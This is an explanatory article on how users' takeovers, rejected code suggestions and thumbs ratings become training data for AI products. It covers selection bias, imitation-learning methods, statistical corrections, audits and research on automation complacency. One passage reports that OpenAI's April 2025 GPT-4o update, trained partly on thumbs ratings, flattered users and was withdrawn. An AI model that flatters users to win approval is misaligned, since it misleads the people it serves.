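# Users' corrections as training data: selection bias, attention and blame when customers supervise AI products

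## How a user's correction becomes training data

A user correction is any act by which a user overrides, rejects, edits or rates a system's output during ordinary use. For example, a driver takes the wheel back from a car that was steering itself, a programmer types past a line of code that the editor suggested, or someone chatting with an assistant clicks the thumbs-down under an answer. Users do this mostly to arrive safely or get some work done, but the developer may record their corrections and train the next version of the product on them. In that case, the customers are supervising the product, which is work that AI companies otherwise hire staff to do.

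The usefulness of a record of corrections depends on which errors it includes, and users can't correct errors they don't notice. It therefore matters whether people keep paying attention to a system that is right almost every time. If a user misses an error and a car crashes or code ships with a security flaw, is the user responsible for having agreed to watch, or is the company responsible for having relied on them?

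### From the act to the next version

Tesla sells a product named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads. The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully automated), and despite its name FSD is at Level 2. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) explains that at this level the system controls speed and lane position, while the human must monitor it and resume control whenever necessary. The driver's role therefore changes from operating the car to supervising it. The driver is still responsible for the vehicle at all times, as TechSpot reported in *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

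Suppose a Tesla using driver assistance fails to slow for someone in a crosswalk and the driver brakes. Resuming control in this way is called a takeover. In its *Customer Privacy Notice*, Tesla distinguishes two kinds of camera recording that can leave the car. One follows a serious safety event, such as a collision or an airbag deployment, and carries the vehicle's identification number. The other, used for what Tesla calls fleet learning, lasts at most 30 seconds, is not linked to the driver or the car, and reaches the company only if the owner has switched on data sharing. So if the owner has not consented and the driver brakes in time, Tesla should receive no video of the near miss, though it may still receive other vehicle data. Tesla also warns in its *Data Provision Disclosure* that battery power, connectivity and the length of the recording limit what it receives, and that the data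 may not capture an entire event.

According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, since the spring of 2026 a prompt has stayed on the touchscreen after each takeover until the driver picks one of four reasons or records a voice note.

People then review the clips. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, whose job was to annotate good and bad driving in footage from the cars and pass problems to engineers. Two recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized pedestrians in crosswalks, though Reuters did not see the footage. The next step is training. Tesla's release notes for *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), republished by Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, credit better handling of traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet. In reinforcement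 learning, the model's actions are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Tesla then sends the new software to the cars, and drivers begin correcting that version.

A rejected line of code takes the same route but involves far fewer people. An assistant displays a suggestion in the editor, and the programmer, who can accept it by pressing Tab, keeps typing instead. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, in the documentation of the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, describes one way to log this. If the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds, or makes some other edit, the editor reports a rejection directly to the training system, which updates the model and sends it back to the editor. Because of the time limit, the editor also reports a rejection when the programmer is still reading the suggestion or has gone to answer the phone.

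When a user clicks either thumb, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes how a click can then change a model. In reinforcement learning, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which are numbers that rate an output on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI then evaluates the candidate model, tries it on a small number of users, and releases it to the rest.

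These three corrections differ in how far the user intended them as feedback. The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, while the untouched code suggestion is implicit feedback, which somebody infers from the user's behavior. A takeover starts out implicit, because braking doesn't state a judgement, and gains an explicit part when the driver gives a reason. Implicit feedback is easy to gather because nobody has to do anything extra, but the developer has to guess what it meant. A rule like the 10-second timer applies one such guess to every case.

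The speed of the loop also matters, because once training has changed a model, last month's corrections concern outputs that it might no longer produce. Engineers therefore value on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. The only way to get it from customers is to put each new version in front of them quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can complete the whole cycle in about five hours. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, most developers of language models instead train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers, and release a new model every few months.

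### Four uses of one correction

A company can use corrections in at least four ways, and evidence that a correction works well for one is only weak evidence that it works well for the others.

Finding failures is the least demanding use of the log. An engineer can learn where to look from a single clip of a car driving into a construction zone, even if nobody knows how common the problem is. Failures can also be found outside the log. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started projects after seeing FSD's mistakes in news reports or on social media, including one prompted by a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera.

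Measuring quality requires a count and something to divide it by. Two large screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed the miles FSD covered between driver interventions, a figure that one former employee said went up and down like the stock market. It can rise because the software got better, but also because people drove more highway miles or stopped paying attention. Comparisons also need a starting point. Tesla announced in November 2026 that version 15 of FSD had cut critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not disclose how far the previous version went between such interventions, or under what conditions.

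A correction can also supply an example to imitate if the user has produced something better. A thumbs-down doesn't include a better answer. A takeover includes the driver's steering and braking, but a last-second stop is a poor example of how to approach a crosswalk. The car should have slowed down several seconds earlier, and the driver never demonstrated that.

Alternatively, the developer can turn the correction into a reward by scoring rejected suggestions low and accepted ones high. The model then learns by trial and error which suggestions score higher, so nobody needs to know what the right output would have been.

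Edits show the difference between imitation and reward most clearly, because a single edit can serve as either. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) represent each edit as three items: a context *x* (such as a request for an email), the system's draft *y*, and the user's edited version *y′*. A developer can train on these in three ways.

- Imitation: make the model more likely to write *y′* when it meets *x*.
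- Preference: assume only that *y′* is better than *y*, and train the model to favor the better of the two.
- Cost: measure how far apart *y* and *y′* are, and train the model to keep that distance small. This is a reward with its sign reversed.

Misra and colleagues measure the distance between two texts as the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of word fragments needed to turn one into the other.

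If a user changes five words of a hundred-word draft email, imitation treats all hundred as a model answer, including the ninety-five that the user may only have skimmed. Misra and colleagues point out that users may improve a draft only partway, and copying *y′* then teaches the model to stop partway as well. The preference method still works in this case, since a half-repaired email is better than the original. The cost method, however, can badly misjudge an error, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but counts as about as small an edit as fixing a comma. It also assigns zero cost to a draft that the user never read. Misra and colleagues prove that the methods have different trade-offs, depending on the users, the data and the class of models, so none of them is right for every case.

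Companies use feedback both to train models and to evaluate them, sometimes awkwardly. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Such ratings were also among the metrics in the user tests that favored release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users.

A logged correction does not necessarily train a shared model. Nedelea describes how, in FSD version 15, the car slows for speed cameras, but if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera, that car stores the preference. Companies may also use logs for purposes other than training. In 2021 GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, listed separate purposes for the usage data it collected, including giving its models positive and negative examples, evaluating the product and detecting abuse. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to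 use thumbs feedback to analyze its service, conduct research and study user behavior, as well as to train models.

Companies differ considerably in how much outsiders can learn about their use of corrections in training. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on outputs that users of individual plans accept or modify, and on their thumbs ratings, unless they opt out. Business plans were exempt. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if a user clicks a thumbs rating, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Driver takeovers are harder to trace. In its June 2026 release notes, as copied by Tessie, Tesla mentions hard examples from the fleet in one line and asks drivers for an intervention reason in another, but doesn't connect the two. Readers of those notes can't tell whether a given takeover is used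 as a penalty, a demonstration or an entry in a count, or not used at all.

### Users, paid annotators and test drivers

Before developers turned to customers for such judgements, they hired annotators to rate or label outputs, and carmakers put employees in test cars, as they still do. The table compares annotators, test-car employees and customers in general terms, and some employers and products differ from it.

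| | User | Paid annotator | Company test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whatever the user picks up from the product | The employer can train and check | The employer can train and check |
| Instructions | Warnings and on-screen prompts | A set labeling task | A set route or test |
| Time to judge | Seconds in a car, longer with text or code | After the event, with replay | Seconds, but watching is the job |
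| Pay | None, and often a subscription fee | Usually by the hour | Wages |
| Exposure to harm | A crash, faulty code, bad advice | Monotony, footage of crashes and near misses | A crash |

Pay does not guarantee good labels. Ludlow (2022) reported that Tesla's labelers in Buffalo earned less per hour than colleagues doing the same job in San Mateo. Four years later, former Tesla labelers told Reuters that the work was monotonous and generally poorly paid, that turnover was chronic, and that priorities shifted with directives from Elon Musk and the engineers. Conditions differ between employers. The four contractors for Uber's AI-training business interviewed in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) said that it paid more per hour than similar jobs they had held. Paying labelers does let an employer give them instructions and check their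 labels, and Misra and colleagues note that preference labels from hired annotators typically need such a check.

Test drivers are closer to the user's position, because they too have to react while the car is moving. Tesla runs its own marked cars to gather road data, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023). Reuters reported that Tesla staff tested robotaxi prototypes from six in the evening until dawn for weeks before an unveiling in October 2024. When the company began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put safety monitors in the front passenger seat and had others watch remotely, and all of them could take control. Unlike a customer on the way home from work, those people had no errand of their own to think about.

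Misra and colleagues assume that users' edits are of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the finished text. That seems fair for edits, and for takeovers, which drivers make to avoid a crash. The assumption is much weaker for any further information the developer requests. Drivers told Electrek that they tap a random reason to clear Tesla's prompt from the screen, and it is hard to see why they would do otherwise when the available reasons don't fit and they need to watch the road. The same record may then contain a driver's genuine decision to brake and a randomly chosen reason for it.

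The largest difference between a labeler and a driver is their exposure to the error they review. A labeler watches a near miss afterward, which can be distressing, and Tesla restricted access to the clips of near misses with pedestrians. The driver and any passengers are in the car when it happens, and a pedestrian in the crosswalk is exposed to the same error without having agreed to supervise anything.

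## Statistical theory: what recorded corrections leave out

When a driver brakes because the car has not recognized a pedestrian, the takeover goes into the log. If the driver doesn't notice either, and the pedestrian jumps back in time, there is no takeover to log. Drivers also take over in situations that the car would have handled. The number of logged takeovers is therefore a sum:

takeovers logged = (errors × share of errors that drivers catch) + needless takeovers

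A developer wants to know the number of errors but sees only the total number of recorded corrections. The table uses invented numbers for two versions of the same software. Version 2 makes fewer errors, but drivers have come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its errors.

| Per 1,000 miles | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Share that drivers catch | 90% | 60% | |
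| Errors caught | 9 | 4.8 | −47% |
| Needless takeovers | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Takeovers logged | 14 | 8.8 | −37% |
| Errors missed | 1 | 3.2 | +220% |

The software improved, but the improvement looks almost twice as large in the log as it was. The distance between takeovers, the kind of figure that Tesla displayed in its Utah office, rose from 71 miles to 114. Meanwhile, the errors that nobody corrects more than tripled, so version 2 may well be more dangerous to ride in.

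Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give a reason to expect this pattern: as a system improves, its supervisors trust it to recover from small mistakes and step in later. In the paper's experiment, people supervising a simulated car sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Measuring how far drivers' attention falls takes laboratory and road studies.

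The log is also consistent with a much better outcome. If drivers of version 2 still caught 90% of errors and made the same four needless takeovers, 8.8 takeovers would mean only 5.3 errors per 1,000 miles. Errors would have fallen by almost half, and missed errors would have fallen too. Logging ten times as many miles would make the 8.8 figure more precise, but it wouldn't help the developer tell which outcome had occurred.

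Takeover counts can also put problems in the wrong order. Suppose that in every 1,000 miles, a car brakes hard for shadows twice and drifts too close to cyclists four times. If every driver notices the braking but only one in four notices the drifting, the log will contain two takeovers for shadows and one for cyclists. Engineers who work from the top of the list will then fix the braking first.

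### Training on takeovers

The selection problem gets worse when developers use the log for training as well as counting, because they then have to decide what the unlogged moments mean. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, have worked on versions of this question since before driver assistance was common.

In the simplest form of imitation learning, an expert performs the task and the system learns to predict the expert's actions. This works badly once the system acts by itself, because a small mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, where the system is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a system that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered can make as many as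 T²ε mistakes over T steps by itself. With one error per thousand decisions and a hundred steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive and has the expert state the right action for every situation the learner reaches. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains, and repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost then grows roughly as uTε. Here ε refers to the situations that the learners themselves reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. On a wide road u is small, because a good driver can recover from a wobble in a few steps. At a cliff edge u may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bound assumes the learner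 can match the expert closely in the situations it visits, and doesn't guarantee performance with limited data.

DAgger avoids the kind of selection problem shown in the table because the expert labels every situation, including dull ones and ones that looked fine. But customers won't continually state the correct steering angle while riding in a car. According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), even hired experts do this poorly, because people rely on feeling the car respond to their steering.

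Kelly and colleagues therefore let the human decide when to step in, which is why their method is called human-gated (HG) DAgger. The learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only the expert's actions during that stretch become training labels. In a small test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the resulting system had no collisions and never left the road. The system trained with DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and the one trained with plain imitation had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that the car test produced too little data for statistical significance.

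This is very close to how a customer supervises driver assistance, except that Kelly and colleagues had an expert watching for errors and a separate safety driver monitoring the car, while a customer does both jobs. In a footnote, they warn that the method doesn't suit settings where the human can't quickly identify and react to danger.

If the human chooses when to intervene, an overlooked error gets no label. In the data format of *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the field for the human's action is empty at such moments. The labels that do exist come from recoveries, such as the last-second stop at the crosswalk. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a system trained only on recoveries may copy them perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

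### When silence counts as approval

The absence of a correction is useful information when the supervisor is paying attention, and Spencer and colleagues' solution is to learn from it too. Their method treats whatever the learner did without interruption as good enough, the last stretch before a takeover as bad, and the expert's recovery as an example to copy. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, with a human told to intervene as consistently as possible. The car learned to avoid collisions and drove more smoothly than one trained with HG-DAgger, though it needed more samples.

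Training on silence as if it were approval becomes harmful when the supervisor misses errors. For version 1 in the table, one error in ten would count as approved. For version 2, 3.2 errors out of 8, or 40%, would count as approved, and the next version would learn to repeat them. HG-DAgger discards the moments without a takeover, so it would only fail to learn from those errors.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods with human supervisors who often stepped in late. On a simulated highway, the car trained to treat silence as approval crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side in every test run. This happened in 85% of runs with HG-DAgger and 34% with a method that allows for the delay. However, at a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection, treating silence as approval worked slightly better than HG-DAgger. The assumption that silence means approval is evidently not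 always disastrous, but a developer who doesn't know how attentive the supervisors were can't tell in advance whether it will be.

Even a recorded takeover may not show where the error was. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before people stepped in as at other times. People intervened when the robot had stopped making progress for a while. Their own actions after taking over were often not very good, and were worse on average than when people demonstrated the task from the start.

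One response is to give some takeovers more weight in training than others. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the quality of human guidance depends on people's skill and their mental and physical state. Their method trains more often on takeovers it estimates to be better than what the system would have done. This reduces the damage from bad corrections, but it can't supply corrections that nobody made.

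### Who rates and who doesn't

Ratings have a similar problem, though here it often makes the product look worse than it is. In an invented example, 83% of 100,000 chatbot conversations leave the user satisfied. Satisfied users click a thumb 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 9.5% of the time. For simplicity, everyone who clicks chooses the thumb they mean.

- The 83,000 satisfactory conversations produce 830 thumbs-up.
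- The 17,000 unsatisfactory ones produce 1,615 thumbs-down.
- Approval appears to be 830 out of 2,445, or 34%.

In general, if *q* is the share of satisfied users, and *a* and *b* are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who rate, then

apparent approval = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Apparent approval equals *q* only when *a* and *b* are equal or everyone feels the same way. It can also change when *q* doesn't. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to find and satisfied users start rating 2% of the time, apparent approval rises from 34% to 51% without any change in the model.

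Statisticians say that the ratings are missing not at random, which means that whether a case gets a rating depends on the quality the rating is meant to measure. Other kinds of missing data are easier to correct for. If a software fault deletes half the ratings at random, the rest are still representative. If people on phones rate less often than people on laptops, but satisfied and dissatisfied users of each device are equally likely to rate, the developer can calculate approval for each device and weight the two results by actual use. That doesn't work when dissatisfied laptop users rate more often than satisfied ones, because the developer would need to know who was satisfied to correct for the difference.

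The developer has to estimate three unknowns from only two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each row of this table produces 830 thumbs-up and 1,615 thumbs-down per 100,000 conversations, apart from rounding.

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 83% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 32% |

The last row looks less plausible than the others only because of a belief about how people use rating buttons, and nothing in the counts supports that judgment. Takeover counts are even less informative, because a single total depends on the number of errors, the share of them caught and the number of needless interventions.

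### A simulation with a known answer

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both at Cisco, tested how well statistical methods can recover true quality from such ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. To have known answers to check against, they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four model responses each, all scored by GPT-4. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, and 62.5% of responses met that threshold. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. Satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users rated up to ten times as often.

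A plain average of the simulated ratings put quality at 26.2%, 36 points too low. Weighting each topic by its real share of the responses raised the estimate only to 37.9%, because dissatisfied users were still overrepresented within each topic.

The most successful method was a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and adjusts them to the data. Morandi and Viswanathan supplied rough assumptions about how users behave (about 7% of satisfied users rate, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to) but no strong assumption about quality itself. The model estimated quality at 54.8%, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically 40 points wide. That is narrow enough to show that the plain average was wrong, but too wide to tell whether a new version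 is a few points better than the old one.

Four other Bayesian models lacked this information about response rates, and their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. Three were too low, and one was too high, at 85%. The usual way to choose between models is to compare how well they predict ratings that were not used to fit them, but this would not have exposed all four. When Morandi and Viswanathan ran this test, a model that was 26 points off did almost as well as the best one, so accurate predictions of ratings do not rule out large errors about the users who didn't rate.

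The correction's success therefore depended on prior information that suited the simulation very well. The assumed 7% is exactly the middle of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulator drew. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the plain average was only 2.5 points off, while the corrected estimate was 12.5 points off because the model was still built to correct for a bias. The simulation was also tidy in other ways. GPT-4's scores stood in for human satisfaction, no simulated user clicked the wrong thumb, and the method discarded about half of the responses because their prompts didn't fit any topic.

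A real company would need a way to find the response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest taking the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down from a dashboard and assuming, for this purpose, that about half of users are satisfied. They argue that this isn't circular, because the model allows a wide range around the resulting rates. But for the invented chatbot above, this method gives response rates of 1.7% and 3.2% (the second row of the table), which imply that 50% of users are satisfied. The estimate starts at the operator's assumed figure, and the overall counts give no reason to change it. Differences between topics might add some information, but the paper doesn't show that they would be enough.

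Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment in which feedback suggested a quality of 34% and the "recovered true quality" was 83%. The invented response rates above reproduce that gap. The example comes from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, and the word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is itself a corrected estimate. The example shows that a gap this large is arithmetically possible, but it is weak evidence that such gaps are common.

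### Clicks and suggestions that nobody saw

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. People tend to click on results near the top of the page, partly because they never look at the rest. A developer who treats every unclicked result as irrelevant will train the engine to keep its current order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, describe clicks with a simple model in which a user clicks on a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

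chance of a click = chance that the user looks × chance that the result is relevant

This has the same form as the first part of the takeover formula, with looking in place of noticing and relevance in place of error. The chance of looking is called the propensity, and a developer who knows it can correct for it by counting each click as 1 divided by the propensity. For example, suppose a page is relevant to 40% of searchers. At the top of the list, where 90% of people look, it gets clicks from 36% of them. In fifth place, where 30% look, it gets clicks from 12%. Dividing 36% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.3 gives 40% both times. Joachims and colleagues used this method, known as inverse propensity weighting, on a working search engine and report a substantial improvement in its results.

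The method requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen. If the chance is zero, there are no clicks to weight, and if it is very small, a few clicks will dominate the estimate. That chance must also depend only on things the developer has recorded, such as the result's position on the page.

A coding assistant fails the first requirement whenever it hides a suggestion. Its acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, doesn't include the hidden ones. Suppose an assistant could display 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers would accept 300. The developer adds a filter that hides 500, including 75 that programmers would have accepted. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 45%, since programmers now accept 225 of the 500 they see. The filter may be worth using, because it also removes 425 unwanted interruptions, but the log doesn't record the 75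 useful suggestions it hid. If the developer trains the next filter on the same log, that filter can't learn that they were useful.

### What randomization, weights and audits can repair

The most direct remedy for hidden suggestions is to show some of them at random. If the assistant shows a random 2% of the suggestions it would normally hide, the developer can count each acceptance as about 50 to estimate how many of the whole group users would accept. Randomization can also measure position bias. If a search engine randomly moves the same results between first and fifth place and they get three times as many clicks in first place, people must be three times as likely to look there, because the results haven't changed.

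Randomizing gives users worse results while the experiment runs. Joachims and colleagues limit this by randomizing only in a small pilot experiment and using the propensities from the pilot to correct ordinary clicks. For search results or lines of code, a slightly worse experience for a few users is usually acceptable. A carmaker can't ethically introduce random driving errors on public roads to see how many its customers catch. It could do so in a simulator or on a closed track, but people who know they are in an experiment may watch more carefully than they would in ordinary driving.

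Without such an experiment, weighting takeovers requires guesswork. If the developer knew that drivers caught 60% of version 2's errors, it could divide the 4.8 caught errors by 0.6 to get the correct total, 8. But it would first have to remove the needless takeovers. Dividing all logged takeovers by the share caught gives 15.6 errors for version 1 and 14.7 for version 2, an apparent improvement of 6% when the real one was 20%. A single share for each version is also too crude, since drivers notice sudden braking more easily than a slow drift. Noticing also depends on the traffic and on what the driver was thinking about, and much of this isn't in the log. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would help, although people can look straight at the road without paying attention to it.

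Another approach is to model how people decide to step in. *MILE* (2025) does this for robots and trains on the whole record, including the periods without interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model in which people tend to intervene when recent progress falls below a threshold. Their model ranked six training methods in the same order as tests with real people did, and models that assumed other triggers agreed less well. The result is encouraging, but it rests on eight participants, and the researchers could measure progress only because they had already trained a reference system on the same simulated tasks. A carmaker has no reference system that drives correctly everywhere.

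Random audits avoid most of these assumptions. The developer draws cases at random from everything the product did, whether or not the user reacted, and has reviewers judge them. An audit of 1,000 random conversations with the invented chatbot would estimate satisfaction at 83%, within about 2 points, whereas the 2,445 voluntary ratings were off by 49 points. Once the developer knows that 83% of users are satisfied, the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down show how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. The developer can use those two rates to correct later ratings for as long as users' habits stay the same. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set of human-judged conversations to check whether their correction has worked.

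Audits depend on a random sample and on reviewers who can recognize an error. The sample isn't random if the company can review only customers who agreed to share data, or if it asks random users for a rating and most of them ignore the request. Joachims and colleagues note that hired judges find it hard to guess what a searcher wanted, and a reviewer who reads someone else's conversation has the same difficulty. For driving, reviewers need footage of ordinary miles as well as takeovers, because clips saved only when the driver brakes can't show errors the driver missed.

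The greatest practical limit is that serious errors are rare. Reviewers would have to check roughly 17,000 randomly chosen miles of each version before a difference between 10 and 8 errors per 1,000 miles was clearly larger than chance would produce. If the errors that matter are a thousand times rarer, they would have to check about 17 million miles per version. No company is likely to have people watch that much footage, so it has to find the rarest and worst errors by other means, such as crash reports, automatic searches of sensor data and takeovers by drivers who happened to be watching.

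## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Drivers' 90% and 60% catch rates in the two-version example were invented, because a developer can't get the real rates from a log. Experimenters can measure such rates in a laboratory because they decide when the automation fails, so they know how many failures there were to catch. Psychologists were doing this with simulated cockpits decades before customers supervised cars.

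### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the difficulty of monitoring automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies. She argues that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include noticing when the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it.

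Taking over is difficult for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again in an emergency, which calls for unusual actions. The operator also lacks a sense of what has been happening. A driver who has to brake for a pedestrian has a second or two to take in the situation, whereas Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge.

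Noticing the failure may be harder still. Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She relies on Norman Mackworth's work, in which people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of the jumps as time went on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. So people get worse sooner than Bainbridge's half hour suggests, but they still notice some failures. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues, probably correctly, that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for human beings. A supervisor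 can still be useful without it, depending on how many failures they miss.

McWilliams and Ward give two explanations for the decline, and both may be true. One is that staying focused on an undemanding task uses up attention, so people tire even though they are doing almost nothing. The other is that people start thinking about other things, perhaps to ward off boredom.

An alarm can replace a human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as some Tesla drivers tap a random reason to clear the prompt. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. A car meets that standard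 when it brakes hard for a shadow, but not when it drifts slowly toward a cyclist.

### The cockpit experiment of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that people miss failures because they rely on automation. Across two experiments, 40 people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants aged 19 to 43.

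Each participant did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four meters for a pointer that had shifted off center. The meters malfunctioned this way 16 times every 10 minutes, and a computer routine handled most of these malfunctions. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

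For one group, the routine's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, the routine's reliability alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes.

The groups started out about equally good at catching what the routine missed, but from the second block onward, people whose routine had constant reliability did significantly worse. After 40 minutes, the group with the alternating routine was catching more than 80% of the misses, while the other group's rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up. Both groups had been good at the task when they did it by hand, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the gap.

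Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a device when they first use it, and stop revising that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. If so, a software update that noticeably changed how a car drives might make its owner more watchful for a while, though the study didn't test this.

Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose routine missed seven malfunctions in 10 minutes were no better at catching them than people whose routine missed two. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe the 1993 result as showing the worst monitoring when reliability was both high and constant, but in the 1992 report only constancy mattered. They also cite research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the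 task by hand. None of this shows what happens when a product's reliability improves from 99% to 99.9%, since even the better routine in this experiment failed once every five minutes.

In the second experiment, participants had only the meters to watch, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People in the main experiment therefore seem to have missed failures largely because they were busy with something else. Watching four meters for half an hour was evidently manageable for people with no other task, at least when failures were that frequent.

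### Complacency, bias and the limits of training

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. A related problem, automation bias, means relying on a decision aid's output instead of checking other information. This can lead to errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which the person follows its bad advice. For example, a programmer makes an error of omission by overlooking a security flaw because the coding assistant flagged nothing, and an error of commission by accepting a faulty line it suggested.

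In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review research on automation complacency and automation bias, and argue that the two overlap because attention is central to each. Automation bias can look like a mental shortcut, where someone considers the evidence but gives the machine's opinion too much weight. In their account, the person may also not have taken in the contrary evidence properly.

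They found that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. An on-screen reminder to pay attention is an instruction, so a company can't rely on it to prevent the bias. Automation bias also occurs in teams, so adding a second reviewer may not prevent it either.

Varying the automation's reliability did work in the 1993 experiment, but this is awkward to build into a product because the simplest way to do it is to make the product worse some of the time. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. She cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She preferred to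 have operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice in a simulator. That maintains their skill at taking over, but it doesn't directly make them notice more. Customers who use driver assistance mostly train themselves, although Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get so little practice on the job.

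### Simulated drives

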